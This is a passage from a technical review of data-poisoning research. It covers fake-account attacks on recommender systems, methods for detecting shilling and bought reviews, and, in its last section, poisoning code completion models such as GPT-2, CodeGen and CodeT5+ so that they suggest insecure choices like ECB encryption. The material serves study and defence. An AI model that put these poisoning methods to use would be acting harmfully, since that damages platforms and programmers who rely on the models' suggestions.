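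Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, designed an attack on the recommendation list itself. The attack minimises a smooth loss function, used in place of the hit rate, that compares the target item's predicted rating with those of the items currently in each user's top ten. It concentrates on 400 influential users, whom the researchers found with an influence function. This function estimates how the predictions for the target would change if a given user's ratings were removed, so the model need not be retrained for each user.

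The larger dataset came from the review site Yelp, with 11,534 users, 25,229 items and about 505,000 ratings. Each fake account rated the target and up to 20 filler items. The table gives HR@10, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets. Without an attack, the average was 0.15%.

| Fake accounts, as a share of real users | Li and colleagues' stronger version | Fang and colleagues, all users | Fang and colleagues, influential users |
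|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.5% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 41.6% | 43.2% | 44.2% |
| 5% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 68.1% |

Fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users, about 58 accounts, put an arbitrary item into the top ten recommendations of more than a fifth of all users. Designing the attack around the top-ten list clearly helps when there are few fake accounts. Picking influential users adds almost nothing on Yelp, though it helps somewhat more on a set of Amazon music ratings.

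At 1% and above, the older attack does nearly as well, which suggests that the victim model matters more than how refined the attack is. This model learns only from known ratings, like the first model in the crime-fiction example, and the attacker knew everything about it in these tests. Both facts probably contribute to the very high hit rates.

Deep recommenders pass the embeddings through a neural network, either instead of taking a dot product or in addition to it. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked NeuMF, which combines the two. Finding the exact gradient would have meant retraining the network thousands of times, so they trained a copy of the recommender normally, then trained it further until it behaved as if the attack had already succeeded. They used this copy to predict which items a new fake user would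 like, and chose those items as the fillers. The method adds accounts one at a time and avoids reusing the same fillers, so that the target becomes linked to many different items.

The results were much smaller than on Yelp. On MovieLens-1M, adding fake accounts equal to 5% of real users (about 300 accounts) raised the hit rate for random targets to 0.99%, about 1.2 times the rate for the best earlier attack. On data from the music site Last.fm, the same percentage of fake accounts caused unpopular artists to be recommended to 52.6 times as many users as before, partly because so few users had been shown them before the attack.

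Missing information cost the attacker little. An attacker who knew only 30% of the MovieLens-1M ratings still reached 0.92%.

### Surrogate models and a missing term

An outsider who trains a surrogate model on a shop's public ratings needs fake profiles that also work on the real recommender. Tang and colleagues found that earlier optimised attacks had mostly used the same model as surrogate and victim, so nobody knew how well the attacks worked on a different model. They also found that researchers had computed the gradient incorrectly.

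Let $\hat X$ be the fake accounts' choices and $\theta^*$ the weights that the surrogate learns from real and fake data together. The full gradient of the attacker's loss has two terms:

$$\nabla_{\hat X} L_{\text{atk}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \hat X} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta^*} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the fake data on predictions, and the second is the effect that passes through retraining. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier work had left out the second term. For example, the derivations by Li and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues let a fake rating change the target item's embedding but assume that real users' embeddings stay fixed, although actual retraining changes all of them.

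For factorisation models trained by ordinary gradient descent, the first term is zero because fake data can affect the predictions only through the learned weights. An attacker who drops the second term therefore has no gradient. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by using special training methods in which the first term is not zero.

As with images, computing the second term exactly means going back through every training step, so Tang and colleagues also tested a version that uses less computation by covering only the last few steps. On a small artificial dataset with 900 real users and 100 fake ones, the target's HR@10 was 56.8% with the full calculation and 36.8% with only the last 5% of the steps.

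They then tested transfer on Gowalla, a record of the places people visited, with 13,100 users and 14,000 places. The attacker used 131 fake accounts, 1% of the number of real users, to promote five places at once. The surrogate was a factorisation model. The table gives HR@50 before and after the attack for three types of victim model.

| Popularity of the targets | Factorisation | Neural (NeuMF) | Item similarity |
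|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of places | 10.1% → 14.1% | 11.8% → 12.5% | 15.0% → 25.5% |
| Next 20% | 3.5% → 5.9% | 2.9% → 5.8% | 2.2% → 8.1% |
| Next 25% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 1.1% → 2.6% | 1.7% → 2.3% |
| Bottom half | 0.05% → 1.8% | 0.2% → 1.8% | 0.7% → 1.9% |

The attack transferred to all three, and for popular places it affected the similarity-based recommender most, although that model has no embeddings. Without the second term, an attack from the same kind of surrogate transferred much worse in most cases. But when the surrogate was an autoencoder, a type of neural network, including the second term mostly did not improve transfer.

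Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote, perhaps because they are far from most users in the embedding space. Their attack on factorisation did reach fewer people with unpopular items, getting popular places recommended to about 500 more real users and places in the bottom half to 230 more. But the relative increase was far larger for the unpopular places, which went from reaching almost no users to reaching 1.8%, about what they would reach if recommendation lists were filled at random.

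### A bridging item

Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD to work with very few fake accounts. They argue that people dismiss poisoning as impractical because it typically takes fake accounts equal to more than 1% of a platform's users. Fang and colleagues had already shown a strong effect at 0.3%, but their attacker had full knowledge of the victim system. The IndirectAD attacker doesn't know the system's algorithm and has only part of the system's data.

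The attack promotes the target through a bridging item that the intended audience is already inclined to like. Mao and colleagues call this the trigger item, but unlike a backdoor trigger, it doesn't have to appear in the input later. The attacker looks for an item that can be promoted with only a small change to the surrogate. The fake accounts then choose both the bridging item and the target, and the optimisation gives equal weight to promoting each. As the recommender shows the bridging item to more people, it also shows them the target, because the two now appear related.

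The main result comes from Amazon Books, with about 22,000 users and 20,700 books. The attacker used data from half the users, so fake-account rates of 0.1% and 0.05% meant ten and five accounts. The attack targeted a cluster of readers with similar tastes. Against a factorisation model, it raised HR@20 from zero to 1.14% with ten accounts and to 0.38% with five. With Tang and colleagues' attack, HR@20 stayed at zero in both cases.

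These percentages represent very few people. The published figures for this cluster are all multiples of 0.0952%, which fits a group of 1,050 readers. If so, five fake accounts put the book on the lists of four people, and ten put it on the lists of twelve.

The evidence at 0.05% is also weaker than the headline result suggests. For randomly selected readers, Mao and colleagues report HR@20 twice with the same dataset, victim and budget. Tang and colleagues' attack scores zero in one table and 0.15%, with an error of 0.03, in the other. IndirectAD scores 0.19% in that second table, with an error of 0.05, so the two attacks are statistically indistinguishable there. On MovieLens-1M, 0.05% is a single account. Adding it appeared to raise HR@20 from 5.8% to 6.2%, but the clean model's score differed by almost half a percentage point between two rows of the same table.

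IndirectAD's advantage is more convincing at 0.1%, where it scored 0.74% and the older attack scored 0.31% in the table with error figures. A crude method that picked the bridging item only by how much more the audience liked it than other users did still scored 0.53% in the reader cluster. This supports the basic idea, since the benefit doesn't depend entirely on finding the best bridging item.

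### Poisons that survive a change of model

Xie and colleagues studied how much less effective fake profiles are when the victim's model differs from the surrogate used to optimise them. Profiles that Tang and colleagues' method optimised on a factorisation surrogate raised HR@10 by 32% when the victim was the same kind of model, but by only 16% to 22% when it was one of three other types. The profiles had overfitted to the surrogate, much as poisoned images tuned to a single network fail on others.

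Their remedy, sharpness-aware poisoning, adds a step to each round of optimisation. After training the surrogate, it shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that weakens the attack most. It then improves the fake profiles against this less favourable model:

$$\min_{D'} \; \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(D') + \Delta\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift and $\epsilon$ is its maximum size. Profiles that still work after the worst shift within that limit should depend less on the surrogate's exact weights. This adds little computation, about one more backward pass per round.

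The table shows HR@20 on MovieLens-1M with 60 fake accounts (1%), averaged over ten runs. The surrogate was the same type of factorisation model as in the first row. BPR learns by comparing pairs of items, and the last three models treat users and items as a network.

| Victim | Clean | Tang and colleagues' attack | With the sharpness step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
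| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The step adds little when the surrogate matches the victim and more when it doesn't, as intended. The hit rate is about 30% higher than with the older attack for BPR, and about 5% higher for factorisation. Xie and colleagues report gains of 48% and 27% for these two models, but those figures match the increase over a clean model. For factorisation, the older attack already achieved most of that increase.

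They also offer a mathematical argument, in which they assume that the victim's embeddings lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. This is a strong assumption because rotating all the embeddings in a factorisation model leaves every prediction unchanged, so two models that make identical recommendations can have very different weights. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments, which showed an improvement for all five victims on all three datasets.

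### Aiming at a group

An attacker may target only some of a site's users. Xie and colleagues used the gender field in MovieLens-1M to promote films to 1,705 women while affecting 4,309 men as little as possible. For popular films, with a factorisation model as the victim, the gap between the two groups' hit rates (HR@10) was 2.7 percentage points before the attack, 4.1 with Tang and colleagues' method and 5.4 with the sharpness step. An operator who tracks only the overall hit rate could miss such a shift.

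In these experiments, a fake account consists only of the items it chose or rated. Some recommenders also learn from a user's age, location or written reviews. An attacker targeting those systems has to invent these details too, and a language model can now write plausible reviews at very little cost. The hit rates in these experiments don't measure how much such details would help an attack, or whether they would expose the fake accounts.

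### People reached per fake account

Multiplying the rise in the hit rate by the number of real users gives a figure that a shop can compare with the cost of a fake account. The table gives this figure for some of the results above and for two other datasets on which Xie and colleagues tested the sharpness step.

| Experiment | Fake accounts | Hit rate before and after | Extra real users reached | Per fake account |
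|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Yelp, known victim | 58 | 0.15% → 22.6% | about 2,590 | 45 |
| Xie and colleagues, MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 60 | 4.2% → 6.4% | about 135 | 2.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, Gowalla, LightGCN | 131 | 1.0% → 2.1% | about 150 | 1.1 |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon Books cluster, factorisation | 5 | 0% → 0.38% | about 4 | 0.8 |
| Xie and colleagues, Amazon-book, LightGCN | 526 | 0.158% → 0.188% | about 16 | 0.03 |

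The rows differ in list length and in the number of targets, so only large differences between them are meaningful. In the last row, each fake account could choose up to 57 books, for a total of about 30,000 fake actions, and the attack showed one of five targets to 16 more people. No combination of attack and victim that Xie and colleagues tried on that dataset, which has the largest catalogue in the table, reached as many as 50 more people.

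Only the Yelp attack would clearly be worthwhile for a seller. To see which row resembles their own system, operators should first check whether the model learns from items that users did not choose and how much of the model an outsider could reconstruct.

### What offline tests leave out

In all these experiments, researchers add fake accounts to a fixed dataset, train a model and count hits. This setup leaves out several things that would make a real attack harder, and some that would make it easier.

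These tests leave out the difficulty of opening fake accounts. Mao and colleagues note that many sites limit registrations from one device or internet address, and that a real attack would also face checks on the timing of actions, bot detection and searches for linked groups of accounts. Their limit of five accounts makes such checks easier to get past, but an attacker would still face them. A real attacker's data may also be old or come from another site, which would weaken the surrogate.

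A test that trains the model only once can't capture how real customers' responses could strengthen or weaken the attack. Once a shop starts recommending the target, customers may buy it, and their purchases create genuine links between the target and other items, so the effect may outlast the fake accounts. If customers ignore the target, a recommender that learns from such responses will rank it lower.

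The datasets also exclude the items that sellers may most want to promote. Tang and colleagues removed places with fewer than 15 visits, and Xie and colleagues did the same for Gowalla and removed books with fewer than ten readers. A product launched last week would not appear in such data, so these results can't show whether new products are safer or more exposed than established ones. In the similarity example, having few customers made the target easier to attach to A.

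Mao and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on live sites, including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp, in which Yang, Gong and Cai used fake joint visits. The attack targets recommenders that count which items people view together. When Xie and colleagues ran it offline against a factorisation model, HR@20 rose only from 6.1% to 6.4%, so a shop needs to test the recommender it actually runs. It can do this on a private copy of its data, with its newest products among the targets and its usual account checks switched on.

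## Finding fake accounts in rating and click data

Some fake accounts will get past a shop's usual account checks, so the shop also has to look for them in its rating and click data before training. The work has four steps:

1. Describe each account with a few numbers, such as how many items it rated and how far its ratings are from other people's.
2. Score each account on its own.
3. Look for groups of accounts that act together.
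4. Delete the suspects' data or give it less weight in training.

Two figures measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of fake accounts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real users it wrongly flags.

### Scoring accounts one at a time

An attacker who promotes an item gives it a high rating that other people mostly don't share. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, look for this with a score called rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA):

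$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u} \sum_{i} \frac{\lvert r_{ui} - \bar r_i \rvert}{n_i}$$

Here $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the item's average rating, $n_i$ is the number of ratings it has, and $N_u$ is the number of items the user has rated. Dividing by $n_i$ gives more weight to a disagreement with the average when few people have rated the item.

Suppose every account has rated 20 items. Most of these items have 100 ratings each, and each account's rating is always one point away from the item's average. The exception is the target, T, which four real users have rated 2.

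| Account | RDMA |
|---|---|
| Real user who hasn't rated T | 0.010 |
| The only fake account, which gives T a 5 | 0.034 |
| One of 16 fake accounts that give T a 5 | 0.011 |
| Real user who gave T a 2, once those 16 have rated it | 0.016 |

A single fake account stands out, but so would one real person who loved T. Sixteen fake accounts raise T's average to 4.4, so each looks almost ordinary, and the people who honestly disliked T look more suspicious than the attackers. New items are especially vulnerable because a few ratings determine their average. There is also no correct rating to check against, since a five-star rating for a poor film may be sincere.

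Zhou and colleagues also measure how similar an account's ratings are to those of the 20 accounts most like it. They expect fake accounts to score low, because random filler ratings don't match anyone's taste. Accounts that look odd on both measures become suspects. The second stage looks for an item to which more than six suspects gave the top rating, and flags those suspects. This clears real users with unusual tastes, unless they also gave the target the top rating. In the paper's worked example, the method flags one real user for that reason. It also misses any group of six or fewer fake accounts.

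### Why near-identical accounts stand out

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a table of ratings by its strongest shared patterns, called components. Every account has a weight on each component, which is large if the account follows that pattern closely.

Two accounts have a correlation of 1 if their ratings rise and fall together and 0 if their ratings are unrelated. If every pair in a group of $m$ accounts has correlation $\rho$, and the group is unrelated to everyone else, the strength of its shared pattern is $1 + (m-1)\rho$. The table compares five fake accounts with real users whose tastes overlap slightly ($\rho = 0.1$).

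| Accounts | Strength of real users' pattern | Strength of fake accounts' pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real, 5 near-identical fakes ($\rho = 0.9$) | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 20 real, 5 varied fakes ($\rho = 0.2$) | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 real, 5 near-identical fakes ($\rho = 0.9$) | 200.9 | 4.6 |

In the first row, the strongest component consists entirely of the fake accounts, so they are easy to find. In the third row, the real users' pattern is much stronger than the fake accounts' pattern. The fake accounts have no weight in this main pattern, so a detector can look for accounts with none, but it would also flag real people whose tastes nobody shares. Some clustering methods have the same weakness. *Unorganized Malicious Attacks Detection* (2016) describes one that sorts users into groups and treats everyone in the smallest group as malicious.

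PCA also can't handle missing values, as *A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments* (2024) points out. About 95% of the possible ratings in MovieLens-1M are missing, so an operator has to fill most of the table with guesses before running PCA.

The second row shows how varied profiles escape detection. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (Cheng and Hurley, 2009) describes an attack that used profiles with little in common and remained effective while avoiding detection by PCA. At the same conference, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang reported that a carefully designed statistical detector could still catch such attacks. They left open whether an attacker could make effective profiles that are statistically identical to real ones.

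Later attacks have come close to evading detection, at least by the detectors that researchers tried. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) found that PCA detected hardly any fake users on the review site Ciao, regardless of the attack or the number of accounts added. In *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023), a detector from 2015 caught at most about 3% of the fake users created by the paper's own attack. It did much better against most other attacks on FilmTrust, a dataset with relatively few gaps. When data is sparse, two real customers may have almost nothing in common, so a fake one doesn't look out of place.

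### Looking for groups

Accounts that look normal individually may still have an unusual number of items in common. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes groups of accounts on the Chinese shopping site Taobao that click both popular products and a poor one, as in the similarity example.

One way to find such groups is to draw a network linking each user to the items they chose, then repeatedly delete users with fewer than $\alpha$ links and items with fewer than $\beta$ links. The network left when no more can be deleted is called an $(\alpha, \beta)$-core. In the similarity example, T began with four users, so it could not belong to any core with $\beta$ above 4. Once 16 fake accounts have chosen both A and T, those accounts and both items belong to the core with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 16$.

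Real customers can belong to that core too, so Yu and colleagues don't treat membership as proof of fraud. They record which cores each user and item belongs to, add other information such as purchase counts, look for communities of users, and train a classifier on known cases of fraud. Their method's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, beat those of earlier methods by at least 13.8% for finding fake clicks and 3.1% for finding accounts that posted fake ratings.

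A detector can also watch each item for a sudden burst of ratings. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) notes that such methods assume the fake ratings arrive within a short time, and that the results depend on the interval chosen. A product launch or sale would also produce a burst.

### Evidence from sellers who bought reviews

Most detector studies add invented accounts to a public dataset and then try to find them. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) had much better evidence, from private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. They monitored these groups and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying five-star reviews. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these from 2,714 competing products, using 80% of the products for training and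 the rest for testing.

| Information used | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers shared with other products | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, dates and other metadata | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| All of these, plus images | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Reviewers shared between products gave the highest recall of any single kind of information. Honest sellers get their reviews from among millions of customers, while sellers who buy reviews depend on a much smaller pool of people willing to write them. A seller can ask for better-written reviews, but finding reviewers who have never worked for another seller costs more.

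The false positive rates are too high for automatic removal. Sellers had bought fake reviews for over a third of the products in the sample, a far larger share than most shops would expect. In a catalogue of 65,000 products where 1,500 have bought reviews, the best classifier would flag about 1,250 of those 1,500 and 7,600 honest products if its error rates stayed the same. The researchers also clustered the products in Amazon's home and kitchen category without using labels. According to UCLA Anderson Review, this flagged about 1,500 of the roughly 65,000 products.

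These results also show the limits of purchase verification, because the recruited reviewers bought the products and the sellers then refunded them. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used public data to find 92.2% of a set of known recruited reviewers. Applying their method to Amazon reviews up to 2023, they estimate that nearly a fifth of five-star reviews, and about an eighth of those with a verified purchase, belong to a coordinated campaign. Verification therefore seems to lower the risk but leave much of it in place.

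Account age and registration details can help too. Twenty accounts that opened in the same week and all chose the same obscure product deserve more suspicion than twenty old ones, although attackers can also use old accounts. Age alone is a poor reason to flag an account, since every real customer was once new. Zhou and colleagues note that registration hurdles such as verification codes reduce the number of fake profiles but also discourage real people from taking part.

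### Attacks with very few, realistic accounts

*Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents STOP, a detector for attacks that use few accounts and imitate real users. STOP describes each account by its activity, its average rating, its ratings of popular and unpopular items, and how far its ratings differ from each item's usual ratings. It links accounts that have rated at least ten of the same items, and filters out users who seem unlikely to be connected with an attack. It then separates lasting links from short-lived ones, which may indicate a joint attack on a target. Finally, it flags accounts that are unusually close to or far from the centre of the resulting data.

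The table shows how six detectors performed on MovieLens-1M, with 5,950 real users and 20 fake accounts that used Tang and colleagues' attack. The counts were calculated from the published rates, which are averages over four profile lengths.

| Detector | Fake accounts caught | Real users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BAG | 19.5 | about 160 | 11% |
| CoDetector | 20 | about 36 | 36% |
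| DegreeSAD | 2.5 | about 18 | 12% |
| FAP | 14 | about 42 | 25% |
| GAD | 20 | about 196 | 9% |
| STOP | 20 | 3 at most | 87% or more |

CNN-BAG's false positive rate was only 2.7%, yet nearly nine out of ten accounts it flagged belonged to real people. CoDetector looks better on this measure, but it caught only 23% of the fake accounts when there were 100.

STOP's results were nearly perfect in most other tests too, but they depend on settings that the researchers tuned on data with known fake accounts. Raising one threshold from 0.3 to above 0.55 reduced recall from 100% to zero. A shop that doesn't know which of its accounts are fake would struggle to choose the right value. STOP can also miss attacks that use only a few accounts. On data from the Chinese review site Douban, it missed all three fake accounts in each of four types of attack, and all six in an attack that used Tang and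 colleagues' method.

Feng and colleagues conclude that such small attacks can't do substantial damage, because the recommender's overall accuracy hardly changed. But an attacker who promotes one item doesn't need to lower overall accuracy. Overall accuracy would not reflect the small effect of the five accounts in the IndirectAD experiment.

STOP's researchers have not tested it on coordinated attacks. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe one such attack in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. A central AI agent directs a group of other agents, which switch roles as they promote an item. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues report that this makes representative detectors less effective.

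An earlier survey by some of the researchers behind STOP, *Attacks and detections in recommender systems* (2025), criticises existing defences for rarely dealing with real, unlabelled data. Feng and colleagues tested STOP on a million ratings from each of four such datasets, including Amazon books and the Chinese shopping site JD. It flagged 10 or 11 accounts in each. One account had rated 22 Amazon books, giving 14 of them full marks and one a low rating with the comment "Wish for a better ending". The researchers found this suspicious, but an honest reader could easily have the same history. They accept that such signs may be innocent and that an operator would need to check them against the platform's logs. Without known fakes, nobody can calculate STOP's recall or false positive rate on this data.

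### Deleting accounts or giving them less weight

Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged account is fake. Deleting its data is worthwhile if

$$p \, C_{\text{fake}} > (1 - p) \, C_{\text{real}}$$

where $C_{\text{fake}}$ is the cost of leaving in a fake account and $C_{\text{real}}$ is the cost of losing a real user's data. With CNN-BAG's 11%, a missed fake account would have to cost more than eight times as much as a deleted real one. The number of people reached per fake account, 45 in the Yelp experiment but far fewer in the others, gives a rough idea of the first cost.

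An operator can reduce the harm of mistakenly flagging real users by leaving a suspect's data out of training without closing the account. Some harm remains because people with unusual tastes are more likely to be flagged, and losing their data makes recommendations worse for others like them.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-GRS*, tried deleting suspected fake accounts from the training data of a recommender that treats users and items as a network. They noticed that training loss falls faster for fake accounts than for real ones, perhaps because the fake accounts resemble each other. After five passes through the data, they deleted the accounts with the lowest loss and trained the recommender again. It still recommended the targeted items, and its ordinary performance fell by up to 41% as they deleted more data.

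Their alternative, Trust-GRS, keeps all the accounts and adjusts their influence:

1. Take the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss early in training. In a pilot test, all of them were fake.
2. Find the items that many of these users share, using PageRank, an algorithm first designed to rank web pages by their links. Turn the result into a probability that each item is a target.
3. Give every user the average probability of the items they chose.
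4. Train again, multiplying the influence of each user or item on its neighbours by one minus its probability.

Mu and colleagues tested Trust-GRS against 12 attacks on three datasets, with fake accounts equal to 5% of users and five unpopular items as targets. Without a defence, the targets' hit rate in the top 50 recommendations (HR@50) was often about 0.2% on LightGCN but reached 9.5% on some other network models. Removing the accounts that PCA flagged made almost no difference on LightGCN. Trust-GRS reduced the hit rate to zero in every reported comparison.

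That may overstate how well it separates fake accounts from real ones. Suppose step 2 gives an attack's only target a probability of 1 and every other item 0. A fake account with 19 filler items then gets a probability of 5%, and so does a real customer who bought the target and 19 other things. Most of the protection must therefore come from reducing the item's influence. The targets also had a hit rate of zero before the attack, so the test can't show whether the method is only cancelling the fake accounts' effect or suppressing the item altogether. That difference matters for a new product with some real buyers, and a rival might even use fake accounts to make the product look suspicious.

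Trust-GRS has a threshold above which it treats an item as certainly fake. Stronger attacks required a lower threshold, but lowering it reduced the recommender's ordinary performance by up to 31%. An operator who tries Trust-GRS should therefore also measure its effect on genuine new products and their buyers.

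## Testing whether poisoned files change code suggestions

Poisoning a code completion model works if the model starts suggesting an unsafe line where it used to suggest a safe one. A test therefore has to compare a model trained with the poisoned files to one trained without them. The most detailed test is still the 2021 experiment by Schuster and colleagues on two small models. Later researchers have used far fewer poisoned files, and some have attacked much larger models, though mostly in experiments where the attacker controls the training.

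### How a model learns an unsafe choice

AES, a standard encryption method, works on data in fixed-size blocks. The programmer has to choose a mode, which determines how AES handles the sequence of blocks. In ECB mode, AES encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and an eavesdropper can see where the data repeats. CBC mode avoids this by mixing each block with the one before it. A program that uses ECB still runs without errors, and some programmers choose it.

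A completion model learns which mode to suggest from files in which other programmers made that choice. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average of

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{code so far})$$

If the model could see only the few words that introduce the mode, this loss would be smallest when the model gave each mode a probability equal to its share of the examples. With 96 examples of CBC and 4 of ECB, ECB would get 4%. If an attacker added 800 files that use ECB, ECB would account for 804 of 900 examples and get 89%.

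Real models also take the surrounding code into account, but the example shows why the amount of poison can be small compared with the whole dataset. An attacker has to compete only with the unpoisoned examples of the one choice being targeted. Only about 2% of the repositories that Schuster and colleagues used for training, or about 56, contained code that selects an AES mode.

Nobody has to alter the victim's code, since programmers reach this choice in their ordinary work.

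### The 2021 experiment

Schuster and colleagues took 3,400 of the most-starred Python repositories from their GitHub archive, using 2,800 for training and the rest for validation and testing. They trained one model based on GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million weights that processes code as plain text. They also trained Pythia, which uses an older type of network, processes a program's grammatical structure, and predicts only attributes, such as the setting that follows a module's name.

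The researchers tried to make the models suggest three unsafe choices: the ECB encryption mode, an obsolete version of the SSL protocol for secure connections, and too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key. They didn't try the last one on Pythia because it can't predict numbers.

For most attacks, the researchers took 800 ordinary files and inserted a line with the unsafe choice into each. Depending on the attack, they added one or two more sets of 800 files with harmless choices, to preserve the model's accuracy or confine the attack to a target. For targeted data poisoning of GPT-2, they used 6,000 files, half with the unsafe choice and half with a safe one. The files had to be grammatically valid, but they didn't have to run.

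The table shows how often the unsafe option was the model's first suggestion before and after data poisoning.

| Model and unsafe choice | Untargeted attack, all files | Targeted attack, target's files | Targeted attack, other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0% → 100% | 0% → 49.5% | 0% → 22.0% |
| GPT-2, old SSL version | 2.2% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| GPT-2, too few rounds | 0.6% → 77.4% | 0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |
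| Pythia, ECB | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Pythia, old SSL version | 0% → 39.5% | 0% → 96.7% | 0% → 11.7% |

The same attack made ECB the first suggestion in every GPT-2 test but in none of the Pythia tests. Training the finished Pythia model directly on the poisoned files raised the rate to only 0.1%, so dilution by clean files probably doesn't explain the difference.

The paper's most striking figures come from model poisoning, which raised GPT-2's probability for the unsafe choice in the targeted repository from 6% or less to at least 98% in three case studies. With untargeted data poisoning, the average probability was 88% for ECB and 24.5% for the unsafe number in the password setting, although that number ranked first in 77.4% of tests. The top option in a long list can still have a fairly low probability, so an assistant that picks answers at random according to their probabilities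 would suggest the unsafe number much less often than 77.4% of the time.

The clean GPT-2 model already included the unsafe option, ECB, among its top five suggestions in every test, so counting how often it appeared there could not have shown an increase from poisoning.

### Targeting one repository or developer

A targeted attack is meant to change suggestions for one project, company or person. The target's files often share text near the top, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or the name of an internal module. In the poisoned files, the unsafe choice appears with this text and the safe choice appears without it, so the model can learn to suggest the unsafe choice for the target and the safe one for others.

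Data poisoning only roughly confined the attack to the target. On GPT-2, ECB became the first suggestion in 49.5% of tests on the target's files, but also in 22.0% of tests on other files. Model poisoning was much more precise, with rates of 73.6% on the target's files and 0.3% on others. ECB suggestions in other files give a defender a chance to notice the attack without knowing who the target is, but they also put other programmers at risk.

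Each figure for targeted data poisoning is an average over three repositories. Schuster and colleagues also chose repositories with distinctive text in most of their files, and they tested the attack on the same files they took that text from. New files in the same project would probably contain the text too, but a project without distinctive text in most of its files would be harder to target.

Overall accuracy did not reveal the data poisoning. The programmer's actual choice was among the poisoned GPT-2 models' top five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model. Pythia's accuracy didn't fall either. But the models got worse at predicting other attributes of the attacked modules. The share of correct first suggestions fell on average from 41% to 29% for SSL and from 60% to 50% for AES. In the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, it fell from 21% to zero.

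### Attacks with far fewer poisoned files

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, attacked models that turn an English description into a short piece of Python. They replaced the safe code in some training pairs with unsafe code that does the same job, and left the descriptions unchanged. The attack needs no trigger phrase, since any request similar to those descriptions can produce the unsafe version.

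The researchers altered 20 examples, or 2.9% of a small training set. CodeT5+, a pretrained model with 220 million weights, gave unsafe code for 33% to 41% of the relevant test descriptions, depending on the kind of weakness. CodeBERT, another pretrained model, did so for 12% to 33%, and a model trained from scratch for 6% to 9%. Without poisoning, none of the three gave unsafe code for these descriptions. With 40 altered examples, the highest rate was about 81%.

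The researchers checked every answer by hand, which is more reliable than automatically scanning for code fragments but limits the size of the test. Each rate comes from 33 or 34 descriptions, so one answer changes it by about three percentage points. CodeBERT's results ranged from 4 unsafe answers out of 34 for one kind of weakness to 11 out of 33 for another, so it is quite possible that the kind of weakness affects the attack, although the researchers conclude that it doesn't. Their evidence that the attack leaves ordinary performance intact is also limited, because they measured how closely the generated code matched a reference answer and didn't run it.

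Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested in *TrojanPuzzle* whether the number of poisoned files or their share of the data matters more. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of public code models, on 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned. In their simplest attack on a model with 350 million weights, at least one of ten answers was unsafe for 41.9% of prompts. Doubling the training set while keeping the same poisoned files lowered this to 36.3%. For one of the four unsafe choices, they also tripled the training set, and the highest rate they saw fell only from 80% to 77.5%.

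This is very different from the item-similarity recommender, where the number of fake accounts needed grew almost in proportion to the shop's size. But the poisoned files in the tripled set probably still outnumbered the honest examples. Judging by how often the safe version of that choice appears elsewhere in the same collection, 80,000 files would contain about 29 honest examples and 240,000 would contain about 86, compared with 160 poisoned files. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if honest examples greatly outnumbered poisoned ones.

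A larger model helped only slightly. With 2.7 billion weights, the rate was 35.4%.

In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) used even less poison on CodeGen, adding 20 poisoned files to 80,000 clean ones. The simplest attack succeeded on 52%, 89% and 85% of prompts for three unsafe choices. Across eight attacks, success ranged from 17% to 89%, and the weakest attack used 140 files. After the researchers removed the files they had traced as poison, the rates fell to 3% or less, which is good evidence that those few files had caused the behaviour.

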